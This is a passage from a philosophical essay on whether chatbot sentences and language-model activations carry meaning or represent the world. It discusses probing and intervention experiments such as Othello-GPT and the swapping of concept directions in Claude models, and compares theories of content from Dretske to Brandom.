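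Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue against Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald's proposal that model outputs derive a meaning from the text on which the models were trained. Suppose people had always written the same sentences as they do now, but meant something quite different by them. A language model would have learned the same patterns and produced the same outputs, so what the words mean makes no difference to the model. That seems right, but the same is true of people. If the natives of Jones's new planet call schmorses "horses", a child who grows up there could have a brain that works just like that of a child on Earth, and she would still mean something different by the word. We don't conclude that either child's words are meaningless.

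They need to explain why chatbots' sentences at least seem to mean something. They answer that readers pretend a competent speaker of English wrote the sentences, which gives them what they call *ersatz* meaning. If you ask whether any mammals can fly and a chatbot mentions bats, you take "bat" to mean the animal, because that makes the reply relevant and you may learn something from it. Strictly speaking, though, "bat" means nothing there on this view. This account fits how we read a trail left by an ant, but it fits a chatbot less well. The ant's trail looked like English by pure luck, whereas the chatbot would not have produced "bat" if people had not used the word to talk about bats.

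### Words without thoughts

Even if the chatbot's sentence is about an animal, the chatbot may not be *thinking* about one. Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish whether a word refers from whether whatever produced it refers, and they try to answer only the first question. Grindrod likewise allows that a system might use words meaningfully without having any beliefs. The announcement about the train to Leeds was false, but nobody thinks the loudspeaker had a false belief about the train. A jay's memory, by contrast, can be accurate or inaccurate even though the jay has no words for what it remembers.

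Keeping these questions apart takes some effort with language models. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) coin the term "linguistic pareidolia" for our tendency to find a mind behind fluent language, much as we find faces in clouds. They point out that even a remark such as "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" can encourage this tendency, because we are used to "says" having a speaker as its subject. They argue that fluency is not enough to show that such an impression is correct, though they don't claim that every such impression is mistaken.

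Suppose the chatbot had written "I believe that a bat is stuck in the window". On Grindrod's account, "believe" means what it means when anyone else uses it, because the chatbot has copied it from people who used it to report beliefs. The sentence is therefore meaningful, and it is false if the chatbot has no such belief. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would have to say that the sentence is neither true nor false.

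## Do the internal states of language models represent anything?

A chatbot's sentence can be about a bat even if none of the chatbot's internal states are. To find out whether any are, researchers have to examine what happens between the question and the reply. They can do this in far more detail than with a jay or a child, because they can record every number a model computes, change some of them and run the model again.

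### How a model gets from text to an answer

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of Poland is", for example, it might give "Warsaw" a probability of 0.6 and "Kraków" 0.05. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, a program compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually comes next in a passage somebody has written. It then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how strongly its parts affect one another, to make that token more probable. The program repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

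Many models then go through further training. People choose the answer they prefer from each of many pairs, and engineers train a second network to predict these choices. They then use its scores to adjust the model. Engineers also reward the model for succeeding at tasks that a computer can check, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests.

A model's weights normally stay the same while people use it, but its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its answer, change from one text to the next. The model has many layers, and at each token every layer takes a long list of numbers, adds to it and passes it on. The list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers can then ask whether movement in some direction through this space corresponds to anything of interest, such as how far north a city is. Activations are the counterpart of cells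 firing in a rat's brain, so they are the natural place to look for states with content.

### Finding information and testing its use

A probe is a small, separate program used to estimate some fact from a model's activations. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark applied probes to two families of language models, Llama 2 and Pythia. From the activations, a simple probe could estimate the latitude and longitude of a place named in the text, or the date of an event.

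A match between a model's internal states and the world does not by itself show that the model contains a map or a calendar. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) explains why. Suppose the neurons in someone's brain differ slightly in colour, and their shades happen to match some pattern in the surroundings. The shades don't represent that pattern, because nothing in the brain responds to the shades. A match with the world may also be a by-product of a match with text. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that words for similar colours tend to produce similar activations in language models. But people also write about similar colours in similar ways, so the models may be using only patterns in how people write.

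Comparing models doesn't settle what their states represent. As models grow, their activations seem to sort things in increasingly similar ways, and some researchers have proposed that this is because the models are converging on the structure of reality. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object that two models can be similar in this way without our knowing what the states of either are about. Both models could have a state that occurs for dogs and for the occasional fox, and the disjunction problem would arise for each. Landau and Keren also report work by Gröger and colleagues, who showed that larger models offer more opportunities for chance matches. Correcting for this removed many of the reported similarities, though some more local ones remained.

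Researchers therefore also carry out interventions, in which they change an activation and see what happens to the output. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding's criteria for representation, also from 2023, help to show what each method contributes. An activation represents some property, such as a city's latitude, only if it meets three conditions:

- Information: the activation carries information about the property.
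- Use: the model uses this information to perform its task.
- Possible error: the activation can get the property wrong.

Probes test whether an activation carries information about something, and interventions test whether the model uses that information. Neither method settles what counts as an error, because that requires knowing what the activation is supposed to correspond to.

An early experiment on the board game Othello combined the two methods. In Othello, placing one disc can turn over several of the opponent's, so it is hard to work out the position from a list of moves. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model only on such lists, and it learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly. A probe could read the state of each square from the model's activations with an error rate below 2 per cent. The same kind of probe was wrong about a quarter of the time on an untrained network.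 The researchers then altered the activations until the probe read a different position, for instance with one disc turned over. The model's predictions changed to moves that were legal in the altered position, even when no real game could have led to it.

Neel Nanda and others later found that the model's states were easier to read as "the current player's disc" and "the opponent's disc" than as "black" and "white". Researchers can therefore show that a model uses a state and still start with the wrong description of what the state tracks.

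### Replacing a spider with an ant

Othello is a small world with fixed rules. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, carried out interventions on large, general-purpose models, the Claude models made by the company Anthropic. They looked for states that dispose a model to produce a particular word, whether or not it goes on to do so. Their method works roughly like this:

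1. For each layer and each token in the vocabulary, they calculate which change to the activations would most increase the model's tendency to produce that token, either immediately or later.
2. They average the results over a thousand texts, so that effects peculiar to one text matter less. This gives a direction for each token.
3. To read an activation, they measure how strongly it points in each of these directions.
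4. To intervene, they exchange the amounts of two directions, such as "spider" and "ant", and leave the rest of the activation alone.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the spider direction was strongly present in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped it with the ant direction, the model answered 6. They tried 50 puzzles of this kind, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's top answer in 70 per cent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and on Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

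Exchanging the animals took effect earlier in the model than exchanging the numbers, by about 17 per cent of the model's depth. The model therefore seems to use the spider state before it has computed the number of legs. If the spider direction simply contained a little of the direction for "8", the two exchanges should have taken effect at the same depth.

The researchers also tested whether one state could serve several purposes. When they asked about France's capital, language and continent, each time replacing the France direction with the one for China, the model gave the answers for China. In 192 such trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the replacement succeeded 76 times, or 101 times when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and worst for number words. Most failures occurred when the original direction was weak, perhaps because the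 model represents those things in some other way.

The frog's prey signal guides only one kind of behaviour, which makes it hard to say exactly what the signal represents. A state with this variety of uses, leading to the right capital, language and continent, is much harder to reinterpret. If it represented only Europe in general, for example, that would not explain why the model produces "Paris".

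Other results show why it is not enough to find information in a model's state. The researchers used short passages in Spanish and other languages. The Spanish direction was present about as often when the model only had to continue a Spanish passage as when it had to name the language. When the researchers replaced the Spanish direction with the French one, the model identified the passage as French and, when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The model used the same information for some tasks and not for others, so Harding's condition of use has to specify a task.

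An activation can also contain much more information about something than the model uses for a given task. The researchers built probes for the unspoken steps in 90 puzzles and split each probe's direction into two parts. The part that the word directions could account for made up only about 10 to 15 per cent of the direction, measured by variance. Swapping this part changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials, while swapping the much larger remainder changed it in 28 per cent. The second effect mostly disappeared when the researchers stopped the change from spreading back into the smaller part.

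Anthropic has an interest in how people see its models, so outside checks matter. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) includes a contribution from Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the insides of language models. He reports that he replicated the core claims of Gurnee and colleagues on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He is persuaded that models store intermediate results in something like a working memory, but not of every detail that Gurnee and colleagues report.

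The method finds only concepts that have one-token names, and it presents them as an unordered collection. If it finds "spider", "legs" and "eight", we can't tell whether the model has combined them into anything like the thought that a spider has eight legs. The spider state could still be wrong in a simple way if it occurred in response to a description of an ant, but that is far from showing that the model has beliefs structured like sentences.

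### Is the function about words or the world?

The researchers name each direction after the word it promotes, so the spider state might be about spiders or only about the word "spider". One experiment counts against the idea that it is about a word in a single language. When the model had to give the opposite of "small" in Chinese, its middle layers contained the directions for the English words "big" and "bigger". Replacing these with the directions for "long" and "longer" made the model produce the Chinese word for "long". The states might still be only about how words go together across languages.

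On a theory like Millikan's or Shea's, the answer depends on what the states are for. Training produces a certain activation because it helps to improve the model's output; engineers don't decide that it will stand for Tokyo. This process is more like learning than natural selection, because it gradually changes one network instead of favouring some members of a population over others. It differs from the rat's learning because, in pre-training, a program calculates which changes would have improved the model's prediction, instead of rewarding something the model tried. But past success still explains why the state is there and why later layers respond to it as they do, which is what theories of function require. A network that got the same weights by accident would lack this history, as Swampman does.

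The function sometimes clearly concerns text. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model passages with lines of roughly equal length and asked how long the lines were. It answered 46 for one of them. When they replaced numbers in the forties with the corresponding numbers in the sixties, it answered 65. They also asked for the first letter of the number, and the same change turned its answer from F to S. A state that tracks the number of characters can help a model predict where lines break, but only if the count is roughly right. If the count reaches 46 when the line has 40 characters, the state is wrong about the line. Text is part of the world, and even a model that handles only text responds to it directly. So Millikan's and Shea's theories already provide a good case for some original content in language models, though that content is about text.

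Cities are a harder case. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and few people hear about it for a while. A model that still answers "Warsaw" is then wrong about Poland, but it correctly predicts how most people would finish the sentence, and pre-training adjusted it to predict what people write. Fiction raises the same difficulty. If the training text includes many novels set in an imaginary country, a model may develop states that track where that country's cities are supposed to be. These states would improve the model's predictions just as the state for Tokyo does, although the cities do not exist.

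Still, a model might predict text *by* keeping track of the world. Williams describes a model that has to imitate someone who is bad at geography. It might first find the correct capital and then change it to a likely mistake. Its overall task would then concern text, but one step would depend on matching the facts about real countries. Or it might go straight from one pattern of words to another.

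Williams proposes an experiment to tell these possibilities apart, using cases in which the patterns of words differ from the world. Rome, for example, is slightly further north than New York. Suppose people usually write about Rome as if it were much further south, because they associate it with warm weather. We could then adjust a model's activations so that Rome's position better fits either the real map or the pattern of words. If fitting the real map improves the model's performance more, its success depends on a match with the Earth. For a model with only pre-training, better performance means predicting the next token more accurately, even when what people write is false. For a model trained to give true answers, it means giving more of them.

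Chen and colleagues carried out part of such an experiment in 2023. They used a probe to find directions in two models that correlated with latitude and longitude. When they moved a city's activation away from its correct position, the models became much worse at naming the city's country. Moving it closer helped only slightly. Williams points out that they didn't test patterns of words as a rival explanation. They also judged the answers by whether they were true, although neither model had received human feedback. The results are good evidence that the models use these states, but don't show whether the states are about places.

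Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière use the term "vector grounding problem" for the question of what connects a model's activations, which are vectors (lists of numbers), with the world. They argued in 2023 that a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient to solve it. A camera gives the model more numbers, and we still have to explain why the resulting states are about what is in front of the camera. In their view, to represent something in the world, a state needs both a suitable connection with that thing and a history that gives the state the function of carrying information about it. They think training on human feedback can help provide such a history, even if the model handles only text.

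Williams draws a similar conclusion. When people rate answers for accuracy, a false answer tends to get a lower rating *because* it is false, even if it is something a person would be likely to write. The training then favours states that help the model get the facts right. However, people can reward only what they believe to be true. If most raters think that Sydney is the capital of Australia, training will favour "Sydney". Still, people often accept an answer because they have checked it or already know that it is right. Its truth then helps to explain its success, so the function of the model's states need not be just to produce answers that people accept. The case for content about the world is therefore stronger for European capitals than for obscure questions that raters can't check.

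If the model gets content in this way, that content need not be borrowed from those people, even though their judgements help to explain how the model's states acquired their functions. A child who learns the word "cormorant" from a teacher can then have her own thoughts about cormorants, and they keep their content when the teacher leaves. A calculator's numerals, by contrast, have content only as long as people continue to use them as numerals. Human feedback couldn't explain how content first arose, but a theory of what language models represent doesn't have to explain that.

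Training on practical tasks depends less on people's opinions. A program that crashes, for example, fails its test whatever people think of it. Williams mentions SayCan, a robot that uses a language model to respond to requests such as "I spilled my drink, can you help?" by fetching a sponge. Suppose engineers trained the model according to whether the robot wiped up the drink. A state that helped because it matched the sponge's position would then have a function concerning the sponge. If the robot reached for a yellow box instead, the state would be wrong, much as the warehouse robot's state was wrong about the door handle.

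### "It only predicts the next word"

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine attempts to debunk claims about the minds of language models by pointing to how the models came about or to the mistakes they make. They find neither strategy decisive, and one recurring problem is that the arguments assume what they are supposed to prove. Some people use the first strategy to dismiss all these experiments as unnecessary, arguing that nothing inside the models can represent the world because engineers trained them to predict the next word.

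Training a language model to predict the next word doesn't rule out internal states that represent the world, because the goal of training doesn't determine which internal states will help to achieve it. Similarly, natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and it has produced animals with eyes and memories. But this shows only that prediction could produce states about the world. We need experiments to find out whether it has.

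The argument from mistakes goes roughly as follows:

1. If a model had a certain ability, it would succeed at every kind of task for which that ability is enough.
2. It fails at one of these tasks.
3. So its successes probably have some other explanation.

Language models have miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry", but a model may receive the word as the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a limitation of perception. They also point out that people make predictable mistakes about things they understand. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know the ark was Noah's.

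These replies work best when we have independent evidence about what went wrong, as we do with "strawberry". If a defender could blame every failure on some unknown interference, no failure would count against a model. A single failure is also weak evidence about any particular state, because a model might represent a city's position accurately but fail to use it in a long calculation.

Grzankowski and colleagues suggest treating an apparently thoughtful chatbot much as we would treat a penfriend we had never met. They advise caution about whether it is conscious, but think we can assume it has knowledge, beliefs and desires unless we have a special reason for doubt. We do seem to have such a reason. Language models have learned from a vast amount of writing by people with beliefs, so we would expect them to sound as if they had beliefs whether or not they did.

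Freire and colleagues give the example of ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot that some users credited with understanding. They report Cappelen and Dever's argument that this impression soon disappears in conversation with ELIZA, but not with a modern language model. Freire and colleagues answer that models can become less accurate in long conversations, and that better performance might only strengthen the illusion. Interventions are more informative here because they don't rely on our impression of the conversation. The change from 8 legs to 6 would be evidence about the model's internal states even if the model wrote badly.

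### One state and eight theories

The theories disagree even about a single state, and even if we accept all the experimental findings. One example is a direction in a text-only model's activations that varies with the location of whatever city the text mentions. Suppose the model uses this direction to answer geography questions and has had both pre-training and human feedback. The table shows the verdict that seems to follow from each theory, whether or not its author has discussed language models.

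| Theory | Does the state have content of its own? | Fact on which the verdict turns |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske | Perhaps, but more clearly about the text than about the city | What the state reliably indicated when training gave it its role |
| Millikan | Yes | What had to be so for the later layers to use the state successfully |
| Shea | Yes, about places or about patterns of words | Which of the two matches explains the model's success |
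| Burge | No | The model has no senses, and so no perceptual constancy |
| Searle | No | Running a program isn't enough for consciousness |
| Davidson | No | The model and the people it talks to don't respond to shared objects |
| Brandom | Not by itself | Whether the model can commit itself to claims and answer for them |
| Hutto and Myin | No | A useful match with the world is not yet a claim about it |

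It is uncertain whether Dretske's theory would count the model's internal state as a representation, because he required a very strict kind of indication. The word "Paris" may occur in a text about Paris in Texas, or in a novel in which Paris is by the sea. At best, the state guarantees that the text mentions a certain city, not that the city is in a certain place. Millikan's theory requires only that the state agreed with the world often enough in the past to explain why it was useful, so occasional novels and false statements are no more of a problem for her than clouds that set off a monkey's eagle call.

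Searle's verdict would change if the model turned out to be conscious. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the models have experiences, but they compare the states they found with the "global workspace" of a theory on which information becomes conscious when many processes in the brain can share it. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the theory, say in their commentary that the model approximates the functional organisation of conscious processing, but they stress important differences, such as its lack of a body and of a lasting memory for events. Searle would reply that sharing information, however widely, does not amount to experience. The experiments can't settle his dispute with Dehaene and Naccache because they disagree about what consciousness is.

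Burge's and Davidson's reasons apply less clearly to models that can also take in images. Such a model could meet Burge's condition if it recognised a surface as white in different kinds of light by separating the surface's colour from the effect of the lighting. It could also respond to the same cormorant as the person who asked about it, which is part of what Davidson wanted from two speakers. He would still want to know whether the model had the idea that its own response could be mistaken.

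Brandom's theory excluded the parrot because the parrot doesn't know what follows from its words. A chatbot can say that a scarlet thing is red and that a red thing isn't green all over, and it can explain why it thinks so. It can also withdraw a claim when someone objects. But it may lack any lasting responsibility for what it has said. If it contradicts itself in a new conversation the next day, with no record of the first, it is unclear whether anyone has broken a commitment. If engineers gave it a lasting record of its claims and people began to hold it to them, a follower of Brandom would need some reason beyond its not being human to deny that it was making claims.
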